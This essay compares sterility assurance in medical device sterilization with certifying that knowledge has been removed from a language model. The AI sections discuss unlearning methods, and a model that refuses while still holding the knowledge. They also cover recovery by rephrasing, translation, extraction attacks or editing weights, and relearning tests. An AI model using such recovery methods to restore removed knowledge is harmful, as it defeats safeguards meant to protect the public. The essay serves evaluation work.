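# Sterility assurance levels as a model for certifying that knowledge has been removed from an AI model

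## What a sterility assurance level claims, and why product testing cannot show it

A sterility assurance level (SAL) is the probability that an item, such as a syringe or a vial of injectable drug, still carries a living microorganism after sterilization. For most products, regulators want that probability to be at most one in a million (10⁻⁶) before a manufacturer may label the item "sterile". Manufacturers can't confirm this figure by testing the finished products, so they infer it from laboratory measurements of how fast microorganisms die and from the records of a controlled process. Researchers who try to remove a body of knowledge from an AI language model have a similar problem, because no test of the finished model can establish that the knowledge is gone.

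Sterility has no degrees. *Guidance on aspects of a risk-based approach to assuring sterility* (2017), from the international standards body ISO, defines a sterile product as one free of viable microorganisms, meaning those still able to live and multiply. But heat, gas and radiation destroy microorganisms at a roughly exponential rate, so each further minute of exposure kills only a fraction of those left, and the expected number of survivors never reaches zero. *Sterilization of health care products* (2019), AAMI's US standard on choosing an SAL, explains that some chance of survival therefore remains however long the treatment lasts, which makes "sterile" a statement about probability.

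If an item has a bioburden (the number of living microorganisms on it before sterilization) of 100, and the process leaves one organism in a hundred million alive, the expected number of survivors is 100 × 10⁻⁸, or 10⁻⁶ per item. Because an item can only carry a whole number of organisms, an expected count this small is approximately the probability that an item carries a survivor, which is about one in a million.

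The term "sterility assurance level" (SAL) is confusing because a smaller number means more assurance, so an SAL of 10⁻³ is greater than one of 10⁻⁶ but worse. The United States Pharmacopeia (USP), the compendium of American drug standards, instead uses "probability of a non-sterile unit", which it considers descriptive and much easier to understand. The Parenteral Drug Association (PDA)'s *Glossary Terms (Simple List)* gives two conflicting definitions of SAL, taken from different technical reports. One is the probability of a viable microorganism on an item after sterilization. The other is the probability that a batch is sterile, which would mean that a batch with an SAL of 10⁻⁶ is almost certain to be contaminated.

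The probability applies to each item, so a manufacturer can meet the requirement and still occasionally ship a non-sterile syringe. If every unit is exactly at the 10⁻⁶ limit, a lot of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing at least one non-sterile unit, and a production run of a million has about a 63% chance.

### The arithmetic of the sterility test

Pharmacopoeias prescribe a test of the finished product. A technician puts some units from the lot, or their contents, into a medium in which microorganisms grow, and looks for growth. The test uses up the units, so the sample has to be small.

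If a share *p* of the units in a large lot is contaminated, and the test detects every contaminated unit in the sample, then a sample of *n* units passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When one unit in a thousand is contaminated, a sample of 20 passes 98% of the time (0.999²⁰). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave the same figure in its 2004 guidance on aseptic processing, which American Pharmaceutical Review's *How Much Sterility Assurance is Enough?* quotes. The guidance also says the test detects a lot with 10% contaminated units about nine times in ten, which is consistent with the 12% chance of passing given by the formula.

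| Share of units contaminated | Chance that 20 sampled units all come up clean | Clean units needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the share is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001% (10⁻⁶) | 99.998% | about 3 million |

The middle column shows that a pass does little to distinguish a cleaner lot from a dirtier one. A lot with a contamination rate of one in a million is only about 1.02 times as likely to pass as a lot with a rate of one in a thousand.

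The last column comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for *n*. For 95% confidence, a tester needs so many negative results in a row that a lot at the limit would produce them only one time in twenty. For 10⁻⁶ this takes 2,995,731 units, all destroyed by the test, which is more than a lot of 10,000 units contains. Even with enough units, the test can reject product that meets the limit. Product at exactly 10⁻⁶ would fail nineteen times in twenty, and product with a tenth of that contamination rate would still fail about a quarter of the time, because a single positive fails the test.

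False positives from the laboratory would far outnumber real ones in a test of three million units. According to Pharmaceutical Technology's *USP &lt;1211&gt;* (2009), a history of the American chapter on sterilization, a 1982 draft revision described a false-positive rate of 1–2% as acceptable for the sterility test. Testing three million units in groups of 20 would take 150,000 tests. At a 1% rate, those tests would produce about 1,500 false positives, while a product that just met the one-in-a-million limit would be expected to produce three real ones.

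All this assumes that a living organism in the sample will always be detected, which may not be true. According to the 1970 edition of USP, quoted in Pharmaceutical Technology, the test can reveal only that organisms "no longer multiply in appropriate culture media under favorable conditions". An organism that is alive but will not grow in the chosen broth counts as dead. A larger sample can, at least in principle, fix the first weakness but not this one, since even three million vials in the wrong medium would all stay clear.

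USP therefore says that manufacturers cannot demonstrate sterility by relying on the test alone. AAMI classes sterilization as a process whose results cannot be fully verified by later inspection, so it requires manufacturers to validate and monitor the process itself. Assurance then comes from extrapolating a measured kill curve, and under some conditions a manufacturer may release a batch on its process records without a sterility test. In *The limits of sterility assurance*, Thomas von Woedtke and Axel Kramer, two German researchers on hygiene and sterilization, observe that the law requires products to be sterile although nobody has a practical way to prove that they are. They find this odd and suspect that the situation is unique.

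American Pharmaceutical Review also questions why several insufficient pieces of evidence should add up to proof of sterility, when European and American regulators both concede that no single test or monitoring result proves it. This objection is strongest against aseptic processing, in which the manufacturer sterilizes the parts of a product separately and then assembles them in very clean conditions. The article reports that in 1986 people in the industry put the contamination rate of such lines at around one unit in a thousand. The objection is weaker against terminal sterilization, which treats the product in its final sealed package. As USP points out, that process includes a step that demonstrably kills microorganisms, and the manufacturer can measure how well it does so. An SAL of 10⁻⁶ is inferred from that measured step. Without it, the manufacturer has little to extrapolate from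 except a record of its precautions.

### Where one in a million came from

The origin of the 10⁻⁶ standard is poorly documented. A history in Pharmaceutical Technology traces the American chapter on sterilization from its first appearance in 1916. The 1947 revision gave pharmacists recipes, such as steam at 121.5 °C for 20 minutes, but no probabilities. The 1970 edition added sections on the sterility test and on biological indicators, which are carriers with a known number of highly resistant spores. In 1980 the chapter added the D-value, the time or dose that kills 90% of a population, and over the next few years it added process validation and put "sterility assurance" in its title. The history attributes the modern emphasis on process control to the Devonport incident of 1972, in which lax control of a sterilization process caused harm. It does not record who chose one in a million,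 or why they chose it over one in a hundred thousand.

Von Woedtke and Kramer do not give an origin for the number either, and they doubt that it has an empirical basis. They say that both the process settings and the proof of 10⁻⁶ rest on rules of thumb, and that it is practically impossible to find a difference in infection rates between products sterilized to a theoretical 10⁻⁶ and products for which the process ensures only 10⁻³. They give two reasons to expect no difference. Surgical instruments lie exposed to the air of the operating theatre throughout an operation, and a wound infection usually takes about 100,000 bacteria per gram of tissue, though far fewer suffice around stitches. They propose three tiers: 10⁻⁶ for heat-resistant injectable drugs, 10⁻⁴ for heat-resistant devices, and 10⁻³ for heat-sensitive reusable devices that have first gone through validated cleaning.

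The infection argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose that one contaminated device in a hundred caused an infection. An SAL of 10⁻³ would then add one infection per 100,000 devices, too few to detect against the ordinary background of surgical infections. Failing to see such a small difference is little evidence that it doesn't exist, which is the same problem as with the 20 vials. The argument does show that nobody derived 10⁻⁶ from patient outcomes.

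The legally required figure is a convention, and regulators set it differently for different uses. ISO notes that it can also vary from country to country. The European standard EN 556-1, which Australia and China have also adopted, requires 10⁻⁶ or less but lets manufacturers ask for an exception. American rules accept 10⁻³ for some products that never touch broken skin or compromised tissue. *Revised Standard Addresses Sterility Challenge for Manufacturers* (Infection Control Today, 2011) reported that a 2011 revision of the American standard made exceptions easier for products that the full treatment would ruin. ISO's guidance on such exceptions acknowledges that the topic is contentious and that some people saw the document as a way to relax the requirement, which ISO denies.

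So the claim includes a probability for a given product, which is inferred from measurements and which better measurements can prove wrong. It also includes a threshold, which is a decision about how much risk to accept and cannot be derived from measurements of a kill curve.

### What it means to remove knowledge from a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts as the model processes an enormous quantity of text. If the model can describe how a particular virus spreads, that ability depends on many weights that also serve other purposes, so nobody can look up the fact and delete it like an entry in an encyclopedia.

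A model holds some knowledge if a person can get that knowledge out of it more easily than out of a similar model that was never trained on the material. This second model, the never-trained model, corresponds to the clean item. Checking only what a model answers when asked is too narrow a test, since a model may decline a question it could answer.

Developers have two broad ways to aim for that state. Data filtering leaves the unwanted material out of the training text so that the model never learns it. Unlearning changes a model that has already learned the material so that it loses the specified knowledge, called the forget domain. Filtering resembles aseptic processing because both try to keep the contaminant out and depend on how little slips through. Unlearning is closer to terminal sterilization because both use an operation meant to destroy something already present.

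*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines success strictly for the simplest case. The training data *D* consists of a part to forget, *D_f*, and the remainder, *D_r*. Unlearning is exact if the resulting weights have the same probability distribution as weights from training on *D_r* alone. The definition compares distributions rather than two particular models because training involves chance. Agreement between an unlearned model and a retrained one on a finite set of prompts is not enough to meet this definition.

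Practical methods settle for less, partly because retraining a large model from scratch for every request would cost too much. Most of them adjust the weights to lower a score of roughly this form:

*J* = λ_f *L_f* + λ_r *L_r* + γ Ω

Here *L_f* is a term that falls as the model gets worse on the forget domain, *L_r* is the model's error on material it should keep, Ω penalizes straying far from the original weights, and λ_f, λ_r and γ set the balance among these terms. In the variant called gradient ascent, *L_f* is the model's usual error on the forget text with the sign reversed, so the procedure raises the error that training had lowered.

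A model can score well on such a measure by learning to refuse or garble its answers whenever the forbidden subject comes up, which raises its error on the forget text while the knowledge stays in the weights. This is suppression, which Xu and colleagues distinguish from removal because the blocked influence may still be recoverable. They state that refusal does not establish removal. The 1970 passage on the sterility test likewise distinguishes a dead organism from one that does not grow in the medium provided.

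Xu and colleagues describe a further difficulty that has no close counterpart in an autoclave. A request to remove a fact or skill may not come with a list of the documents the model learned it from. Some of those documents may be unidentified, and a convenient forget dataset can leave them out. The operator then treats only a sample of the contaminant and hopes that this also removes the rest.

Suppose a tester asks an unlearned model many questions about the forget domain and gets nothing useful. The arithmetic of the sterility test applies, but questions do not use up the model, so the tester can ask millions of them. A tester who drew three million prompts at random from a fixed collection and saw no leak could say with 95% confidence that the model leaks on fewer than one in a million prompts *of that kind*. This bound covers only prompts produced in the same way, whereas a random sample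 of vials represents the whole lot. Somebody who wants the knowledge will instead rephrase, translate, supply half of the answer, or alter the weights if they have them. Xu and colleagues note that extraction attacks, which try to make a model reproduce its training text, reveal residual information that average accuracy misses. With language models, then, it is easy to test enough prompts, but they may fail to draw out knowledge that remains, as a growth medium may fail to grow the organisms present.

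Relearning tests are meant to reveal remaining knowledge that other tests miss, as a richer culture medium can reveal surviving organisms that a poorer one would not. The tester trains the model further on material from the forget domain and measures how fast the knowledge returns. Because this training can also teach the knowledge afresh, the speed is meaningful only in comparison with a model never trained on that domain and now given the same training. If the unlearned model improves much faster, its weights still held a good deal of the knowledge. If the two improve at the same pace, that is better evidence of removal than any number of refusals, though it covers only the material and training method tested.

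Even a perfect result would apply only to the weights. Many deployed systems let the model search documents or keep notes from earlier conversations, and Xu and colleagues stress that such stores can bring back knowledge removed from the weights. For the model itself, they consider an empirical claim of removal supported only for the access conditions and attacks that someone has tested. Sterilization engineers had the same kind of evidence, but they measured how microbial survival falls as exposure rises, made the process repeatable, and extrapolated to a probability of survival far below anything they could observe.

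Could a developer likewise measure how knowledge declines as the removal procedure gets stronger, then extrapolate to a level that no test of the finished model could confirm? I know of no published work that develops this comparison, so any answer has to be inferred from two separate literatures.

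## Measuring a kill curve and extrapolating it to one in a million

Sterilization engineers can extrapolate past anything they observe because they assume a simple rule for how microorganisms die. In any short interval every living organism has the same chance of dying, and that chance depends neither on how long the organism has already held out nor on what happens to its neighbours. If the death rate is *k* per minute, the expected number still alive after *t* minutes is

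*N* = *N₀* e^(−*kt*)

where *N₀* is the number at the start. Under this rule equal times kill equal fractions, not equal numbers. If two minutes take a million spores down to 100,000, then two minutes also take 100 spores down to 10, and an expected count of 0.01 (about one contaminated item in a hundred) down to 0.001.

Engineers usually write the rule with logarithms to base ten:

log *N* = log *N₀* − *t*/*D*

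On a logarithmic scale this is a straight line that falls by one unit every *D* minutes, where *D*, the D-value, equals 2.303/*k*. According to *A Focus on the Death Kinetics in Predictive Microbiology*, a review of death equations for food microbiologists, Esty and his co-workers proposed the exponential form, and Ball and Olson later introduced the D-value. If a million spores have a D-value of 1.5 minutes, the expected number of survivors is one after 9 minutes and 0.000001 after 18 minutes, which is a sterility assurance level of 10⁻⁶.

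### Why death should be exponential

*Physiology of the Inactivation of Vegetative Bacteria by Thermal Treatments*, a review of how heat kills growing bacteria rather than dormant spores, cites the microbiologist G. W. Gould for the most widely accepted explanation of a constant kill rate. It assumes that all the cells are equally sensitive, and that a cell dies when the water around it delivers one hit energetic enough to damage a single vital target, probably its DNA, beyond repair. The energies of water molecules vary at random, so the fatal hit also comes at random, much like the decay of a radioactive atom. On these assumptions, the last cells alive have survived only by chance, so the kill rate should not change as their numbers shrink.

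The same review sets out evidence against this account. Heat damages many structures in a cell, and several of those injuries could kill it independently. Extensive DNA damage appears only at temperatures well above those that kill growing cells. Heated populations also nearly always include injured cells that can recover, so death isn't a matter of one hit. If a cell dies only after several injuries, the count stays level at first and then falls, which gives the curve a "shoulder". Other curves flatten at the bottom (tailing). According to the review, both shapes are quite frequent.

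That evidence concerns growing cells, and sterilization engineers mostly work with spores, so it doesn't settle the matter for them. But it removes the main theoretical reason to expect a perfectly straight line. Von Woedtke and Kramer consider the line a simplification but the only practicable way to interpret the data, and they note that the European Pharmacopoeia adopts the exponential law without reservation. In practice, the case for a straight line has to come from the curve measured for a particular process.

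### Temperature and F₀

A D-value is specific to an organism and the conditions under which it was measured. For spores of *Geobacillus stearothermophilus*, the usual test organism for steam, *Physiology of the Inactivation of Vegetative Bacteria by Thermal Treatments* lists D-values at 121 °C from 0.1 to 5 minutes, a fifty-fold range within one species. For *Clostridium botulinum*, which causes botulism, the highest value it lists at that temperature is 0.22 minutes.

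Raising the temperature shortens the D-value exponentially. The z-value is the temperature change that shifts the D-value tenfold, and it is often near 10 °C for spores. An organism with a D-value of 1.5 minutes at 121 °C and a z-value of 10 °C would have a D-value of 15 minutes at 111 °C.

This lets engineers add up the killing effect of a steam cycle in which the temperature rises, holds and falls. They convert each minute into the number of minutes at 121 °C that would have killed as much, and call the sum F₀:

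F₀ = Σ 10^((*T* − 121)/10) Δ*t*

Here *T* is the temperature of the load during an interval of Δ*t* minutes. Ten minutes at 111 °C count as one minute at 121 °C, so a cycle with ten minutes at 111 °C and twelve at 121 °C has an F₀ of 13 minutes. Dividing F₀ by the D-value at 121 °C gives the log reduction, which is about 8.7 for a D-value of 1.5 minutes.

The formula uses a z-value of 10 °C by convention, but the z-values of real spores vary. Berliet and McCauley point out that the calculated lethality can therefore differ from the lethality measured with spores, in *How to Prove a Sterility Assurance Level of 10⁻⁶ PART 1*, a technical note from Mesa Labs, which sells biological indicators. The z-values for *G. stearothermophilus* in the list above run from 7.3 to 12.2 °C. A minute at 111 °C is equivalent to 0.04 minutes at 121 °C with the lowest of these and 0.15 minutes with the highest,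 compared with 0.1 in the formula. The temperature record alone can't show which z-value applies, which is one reason to test a cycle with living spores as well.

### Counting survivors, then counting items without any

While many organisms survive, an experimenter can count them on plates. In *Using nitric oxide (NO) for gas sterilization at room temperature*, He, Osborne and Frost (2026) used the usual method to test a new sterilant. They exposed small carriers loaded with spores for different lengths of time, took at least three carriers at each time point, and shook each one in a millilitre of saline to wash the spores off. They then made repeated tenfold dilutions of the liquid until a portion would grow about 30 to 300 colonies on a plate. Multiplying the colony count by the dilution factor gives the number of survivors on the carrier. Where they expected fewer than about 100 survivors,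 they plated all the liquid undiluted and also put the carrier on the agar.

The experimenter plots the logarithm of the count against time and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the D-value. ISO's standard for biological indicators accepts the line as straight if R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is at least 0.8. This test is lenient enough to pass a curve that visibly flattens. For example, a straight line fitted to the invented log counts 6, 4, 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.8, spaced at equal intervals, has an R² of 0.90. That line reaches −6 after about 11 intervals, whereas a line through the last two points would take 39.

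Once fewer than about one organism per item is left, most plates stay empty and colony counts are of little use. The experimenter instead treats a group of identical items, incubates each one in broth, and records how many stay clear. Engineers call this fraction-negative counting. It works because survivors scatter over the items by chance. Some items have one or two and others have none, even though all had the same treatment. If each spore lives or dies independently, the number of survivors per item follows a Poisson distribution, and an item has no survivors with probability e^(−*m*), where *m* is the mean number per item. Turned round, this gives

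*m* = −ln(share of items that stay clear)

The simulations in *Describing the Individual Spore Variability and the Parameter Uncertainty* also combine a Poisson-distributed starting count with a chance of death for each spore in each short interval.

If 37 items in 100 stay clear, the mean is about one survivor per item. If 90 stay clear, it is about 0.1, and if 99 do, it is 0.01. Berliet and McCauley give an example with three indicators, each loaded with two million spores, in one spot of a sterilizer. One stays clear, so the mean, *m*, is ln(3/1) = 1.1, and the reduction is log(2,000,000) − log(1.1), or about 6.3 logs. If two of the three had stayed clear, as in an example in the newsletter *Spore News*, the mean would have been 0.405 and the reduction about 6.7 logs.

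Three indicators give only a rough estimate. With one clear out of three, the 95% confidence interval for *m* runs from about 0.1 to 4.8, so the reduction could be from 5.6 to 7.3 logs. Berliet and McCauley do not give an interval.

The method also has a lower limit. Detecting a mean of 0.01 survivors per item takes a hundred or more items, and one contaminated item in a hundred is compatible with any mean between about 0.0003 and 0.06. Each further log takes ten times as many items, and reaching 10⁻⁶ would take the same three million units as the sterility test. Von Woedtke and Kramer combined plate counts with fraction-negative counts and could follow the curve from 10⁶ spores per item only to about 10⁻². They conclude that experimental data cannot prove the remaining four logs to 10⁻⁶.

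Richards, Lisco and colleagues (2025), in *Nitrogen Dioxide sterilization follows log-linear microbial inactivation kinetics*, measured a curve over this whole range. Most of them work for Noxilizer, which sells nitrogen dioxide sterilization. They ran more than 100 cycles at one gas concentration, varying only the exposure time, and used indicators grown from three different spore crops. They used plate counts above 100 survivors and fraction-negative counts when only some of the indicators still grew. They report a straight line over eight logs, with R² above 0.8, and extrapolate it by another four logs.

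Measuring eight logs and extrapolating four is about the best the method allows. If the line is straight, the remaining error is modest but not trivial. For example, if the true D-value is 10% longer than the measured one, a treatment meant to deliver 12 logs delivers 10.9. An item that started with a million spores then has about a 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ chance of still carrying a live one, twelve times the intended chance. A longer exposure easily compensates for an error of that kind. If the line bends in the unmeasured part, the size of the error is unknown.

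### Biological indicators

An ordinary product carries too few organisms to produce such a curve. A syringe with a bioburden of 100 organisms has one expected survivor after a two-log reduction, which is too few to measure any further decline with plate counts. Engineers therefore use biological indicators, which usually hold at least a million resistant spores on paper or steel. The high starting count lets engineers measure the first six logs of reduction. The known resistance of the spores makes the result conservative, provided the spores are harder to kill than the organisms on the product.

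*Sterility Assurance Across-Sectors* (Lambert, Hansen and colleagues, 2021) explains that anyone who uses indicators has to demonstrate this. It also says that the standards require the full reduction at the places in the product and the load that are hardest to sterilize, such as the far end of a narrow tube that gas is slow to reach. Resistance also depends on the surface the spores are on. Berliet and McCauley advise manufacturers to measure the D-value of spores placed directly on the product, and to stop relying on commercial indicators if the spores on the product are more resistant.

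Conditions at the spot that is hardest to sterilize can decide the result. In *Sterilization efficacy of a warm-air circulation system*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a hydrogen peroxide sterilizer with a fan and heater in the chamber; the sterilizer's manufacturer is one of the groups behind the paper. They put indicators inside long narrow tubes, added water to the packages, and ran half of the normal cycle. With warm air circulating, none of ten indicators grew in either of two kinds of tube in any of three repeats. Without it, all ten grew each time in tubes closed at one end, and two to four of ten grew in tubes open at both ends.

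The fraction-negative formula converts two to four positives in ten into an average of 0.2 to 0.5 survivors per indicator. Each indicator started with roughly two million spores, so even the wet, unheated cycle achieved a reduction of about 6.6 to 7 logs in the open tubes. The formula can't estimate the average for the closed tubes, where ten out of ten were positive. That average was probably above 1.3 survivors per indicator and may have been thousands.

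Lorcheim, Lorcheim and Livingston (2026), in *Chlorine dioxide gas sterilization of cold-chain or temperature-sensitive devices*, describe how a validation establishes which indicator is the hardest to kill. They loaded 1,800 prefilled syringes, with nine indicators inside syringes and nine in separate holders beside the load. They deliberately made the first cycle too weak to kill every spore, so they could see whether spores in the holders outlasted those in the syringes. Once that is established, an operator can check the indicators in the holders without opening any product. They measure exposure as gas concentration multiplied by time, so the "dose" in a kill curve isn't always in minutes. Two of them work for ClorDiSys, which makes the equipment.

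### The half-cycle method

Nobody can make an indicator with 10¹² spores, so nobody can observe a 12-log reduction directly. In the half-cycle method, the manufacturer runs half of the planned exposure with indicators of a million spores each, placed where the load is hardest to sterilize. If no spores survive, the half exposure achieved at least six logs of reduction. The full exposure is twice as long, so the manufacturer credits it with at least twelve.

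Suppose a manufacturer runs the half cycle with 20 indicators of 10⁶ spores each, and none shows growth. The mean number of survivors per indicator, *m*, is probably small but need not be zero. The chance that all 20 stay clear is e^(−20*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* = ln(20)/20, or about 0.15. The manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that *m* is below 0.15. The half cycle then reduces the spores by at least log₁₀(10⁶/0.15), or 6.8 logs, and the full cycle doubles this to 13.6 logs if the kill curve stays straight on a log scale.

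| Indicators tested, all killed | Mean survivors per indicator, at most (95% confidence) | Log reduction in half cycle, at least | Log reduction credited to full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

Going from 3 indicators to 100 adds three logs to the credited reduction without any change in the sterilizer. Half of that gain comes from stronger evidence about the half cycle, and the other half comes from doubling that evidence to get the figure for the full cycle. A larger test is also harder to pass. A half cycle that left 0.15 survivors per indicator on average would pass 64% of the time with three indicators, but only 5% of the time with 20.

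After the full cycle, an indicator that began with a million spores would have an expected 10⁻⁷·⁶ survivors. A syringe that began with 100 equally tough organisms would have 10⁻¹¹·⁶. Taken literally, this is one contaminated syringe in 400 billion, but it is supported only by the assumption that the second half of the exposure kills at the same rate as the first. The test cannot check this assumption because it has just two points, the counts at the start and end of the half cycle, and any two points lie on a straight line.

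If no test organisms survive, the test also gives only a lower limit on the kill. Von Woedtke and Kramer argue that an exact figure requires a treatment weak enough to leave some of them alive. Berliet and McCauley give similar advice because a manufacturer whose indicators all test negative may be overheating the product. They suggest shortening the half cycle until some indicators show growth, then lengthening it again in steps.

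Their alternative is to measure the kill at a weaker exposure and scale it up. In their example, the planned cycle has an F₀ of 24 minutes, and they test at an F₀ of 6 minutes with indicators that each carry 2.4 million spores with a D-value of 1.7 minutes. Between 110 and 730 spores survive on each indicator. The indicator with the most survivors shows a reduction of 3.52 logs in 6 minutes, which scales to 14.1 logs in 24. This measures the slope, and the result agrees with the D-value (6/1.7 is 3.53). But three-quarters of the exposure is extrapolated, compared with half in the half-cycle method.

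In the full-cycle version, which Berliet and McCauley rate as the least robust, the manufacturer shows only that the complete cycle kills an indicator that should need 12 minutes at 121 °C, for example 200,000 spores with a D-value of 2.3 minutes. If the product's own organisms have a D-value of at most one minute, 12 minutes at that temperature reduces their number by at least 12 logs. The test doesn't measure their D-value, so the manufacturer is assuming the one-minute limit.

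Berliet and McCauley exclude processes with curved kill lines from the extrapolation. Hydrogen peroxide vapour often kills quickly at first and slowly later, because conditions in the chamber change during the cycle. They allow a manufacturer to double the exposure in such a process to add a margin, but not to calculate an SAL from the doubling. By that standard, the clean half cycles of Noh and colleagues show a reduction of at least six logs, but doubling them doesn't establish an SAL of 10⁻⁶. The paper nevertheless presents its million-spore indicators as the way to validate that level.

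### A cycle designed for a bioburden of 100

By design, the overkill approach does not depend on what is on the product. A manufacturer that knows its syringes carry 100 organisms each needs only eight logs of reduction to go from 10² to 10⁻⁶, instead of the twelve or more used in overkill. Lambert and colleagues give the similar case of a product that consistently carries fewer than 1,000 organisms and needs nine.

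For steam, overkill calculations commonly assume a million organisms per item with a D-value of one minute at 121 °C, which requires 12 minutes. A bioburden of 100 with the same D-value requires 8 minutes. A half-cycle test uses more resistant indicators, with a D-value of at least 1.5 minutes, so reducing them by 6.8 logs takes about 10 minutes and the full cycle takes about 20. For a product with a bioburden of 100, that is two and a half times the calculated exposure. Many drugs can't withstand this much heat, though steel instruments can.

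The extra heat protects against being wrong about the bioburden. If a change of supplier raises the count from 100 to 10,000, the 8-minute cycle leaves one item in 10,000 contaminated, a hundred times the limit, while the 20-minute cycle is still far below it. If instead an item carries 100 organisms with a D-value of two minutes, eight minutes give only four logs of reduction and leave one item in a hundred contaminated. Twenty minutes give ten logs and an expected 10⁻⁸ survivors per item.

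A manufacturer that chooses the shorter cycle therefore has to know, and keep checking, how many organisms its product carries and how resistant they are. If it sterilizes with radiation, it also tests the extrapolation on real product at a reduced dose.

### Nitric oxide, a validation from 2026

The plate-counting example above comes from nitric oxide experiments by He and colleagues, who work for Sterile State, the company that developed the process. They put the indicators in a small sealed vessel at about 22 °C with 2 millilitres of a solution that releases the gas steadily. The company's normal cycle is 24 hours, so the half cycle was 12 hours.

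They used 20 indicators, five of each of four commercial kinds, with between 1.8 and 3.5 million spores apiece. After 12 hours none of them grew, while untreated indicators grew overnight. The researchers conclude that the 24-hour cycle achieves a reduction of more than 12 logs. The statistics support this, but by a smaller margin than the table for 20 indicators might suggest, because the four kinds carry different spores on different materials and pooling them assumes that all four die at the same rate. For each kind alone, five indicators without growth limit the mean to 0.6 survivors per indicator. For the kind with the fewest spores, this gives a reduction of at least 6.5 logs in 12 hours and 13 in 24.

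He and colleagues also measured kill curves for three species, sampling every two hours, and all three passed the R² test. For the time needed to reach an SAL of 10⁻⁶ they used

time = (log *N₀* + 6) × *D*

and concluded that 18 hours were enough for each species. With a starting count of about two million, the bracket comes to 12.3 logs, so the D-value can be at most about an hour and a half. At that D-value, 12 hours would deliver eight logs and leave 0.02 survivors per indicator, and all 20 indicators would come up clean about two times in three. The half-cycle result therefore fits the kill curves. Each of them relies on a straight line below the point where the measurements stop.

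That point is higher here than in the nitrogen dioxide study. He and colleagues describe plate counts but no fraction-negative counts, so their curves can't go much below one survivor per indicator. They extrapolate about six logs, while Richards and colleagues extrapolated four. One of their bacterial curves did bend at the top. They tested *Escherichia coli* in wet drops because it dies when it dries out. The count fell slowly at first because the gas had to dissolve into the liquid before reaching the cells.

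They call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that the samples were small and that three days of incubation, after which they declared the indicators dead, would not satisfy stricter standards. Noh and colleagues and Lorcheim and colleagues both waited seven days. According to *Ozone as a Next-Generation Sterilization Process in Tissue Engineering and Regenerative Medicine*, a 2026 review, oxidizing sterilants can leave injured organisms that fail to grow in a short test but recover later. If nitric oxide does the same, a three-day count overstates the kill.

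The indicators add uncertainty because their makers designed them for steam, heat, ethylene oxide and hydrogen peroxide, not nitric oxide. In one ozone experiment cited in the same review, one strain of *G. stearothermophilus* was about twice as resistant as another, and the reviewers caution against assuming that an indicator's resistance carries over from one sterilant to another. He and colleagues leave the choice of a worst-case indicator for nitric oxide to later work. If some organism were twice as resistant as theirs, with a D-value of three hours, the 24-hour cycle would deliver 8 logs instead of 16. An item carrying 100 such organisms would end at exactly 10⁻⁶, with no margin.

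## Checking the extrapolation at a reduced dose

Manufacturers who sterilize with radiation check the extrapolation by exposing the packaged product to less than the full sterilizing dose of gamma rays, X-rays or an electron beam. They measure the dose in kilograys (kGy), where one kilogray is 1,000 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram. In its 1994 edition of ISO 11137, the international standard for radiation sterilization, AAMI advises against biological indicators because many organisms, often including those already on real products, resist radiation better than the usual indicator spore. The test therefore uses the mixture of organisms that manufacturing leaves on the product.

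The procedure is now in the second part of the standard, ISO 11137-2. ISO credits its basic ideas to Alan Tallentire, who later helped evaluate the procedure by computer. One version, Method 1, has five steps, shown here for a syringe with about 100 organisms.

1. The manufacturer takes at least ten syringes from each of three production batches and counts the living organisms on them. The overall average goes forward, unless one batch averages at least twice as much, in which case the highest batch average does.
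2. A table gives the verification dose, a deliberately reduced dose that should leave one item in 100 contaminated. The nearest entry above 100 organisms is 104, and its verification dose is 8.0 kGy.
3. The manufacturer irradiates 100 syringes from a single batch at that dose, give or take 10%.
4. A laboratory puts each syringe in its own broth at about 30 °C for 14 days and counts how many show growth.
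5. If no more than two do, the manufacturer returns to the same row of the table and reads off the dose for 10⁻⁶, which is 21.3 kGy.

If three or more syringes show growth, and nobody can trace this to a mistake in the counting, the testing or the irradiation, Method 1 is not valid for the product. The manufacturer then has to measure how resistant its organisms are.

These are some of the rows in AAMI's 1994 table, with doses in kGy:

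| Organisms per item | 10⁻² (verification dose) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 | 11.0 |
| 104 | 8.0 | 11.1 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 21.3 |
| 1,021 | 11.0 | 14.3 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| 1,008,900 | 21.2 | 24.9 | 28.7 | 32.5 | 36.4 |

### The resistances behind the table

The doses come from a calculation. It treats the organisms on an item as a mixture of ten classes, each with its own D-value, here a dose in kGy and not a time. The expected number of survivors on an item after a dose *d* is

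*N*(*d*) = *N₀* Σ *fᵢ* 10^(−*d*/*Dᵢ*)

where *fᵢ* is the share of organisms in class *i* and *Dᵢ* is the D-value of that class. Engineers call the list of classes the standard distribution of resistances. It starts with 65% of the organisms at 1.0 kGy and ends with 0.007% at 4.2 kGy. For 104 organisms the sum comes to 0.0100 survivors at 8.0 kGy and 0.97 × 10⁻⁶ at 21.3 kGy, which matches the table.

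Because the classes die at different rates, the kill curve bends. Going from 104 organisms to 0.01 takes 8.0 kGy, or about 2 kGy per log. The next four logs take 3.1, 3.2, 3.4 and 3.6 kGy. A manufacturer who drew a straight line through the first stretch would expect to reach 10⁻⁶ at 16 kGy, where this population still leaves about 3 × 10⁻⁵, thirty times too many. The mixture of survivors changes along the way:

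| D-value of class (kGy) | Share of organisms before treatment | Share of survivors at 8.0 kGy | Share of survivors at 21.3 kGy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| 2.0–2.5 | 9.5% | 27% | 1% |
| 2.8–3.4 | 2.3% | 55% | 35% |
| 3.7–4.2 | 0.19% | 16% | 64% |

The reduced dose mainly tests the middle of the distribution, but the 10⁻⁶ claim depends mostly on fewer than two organisms in a thousand.

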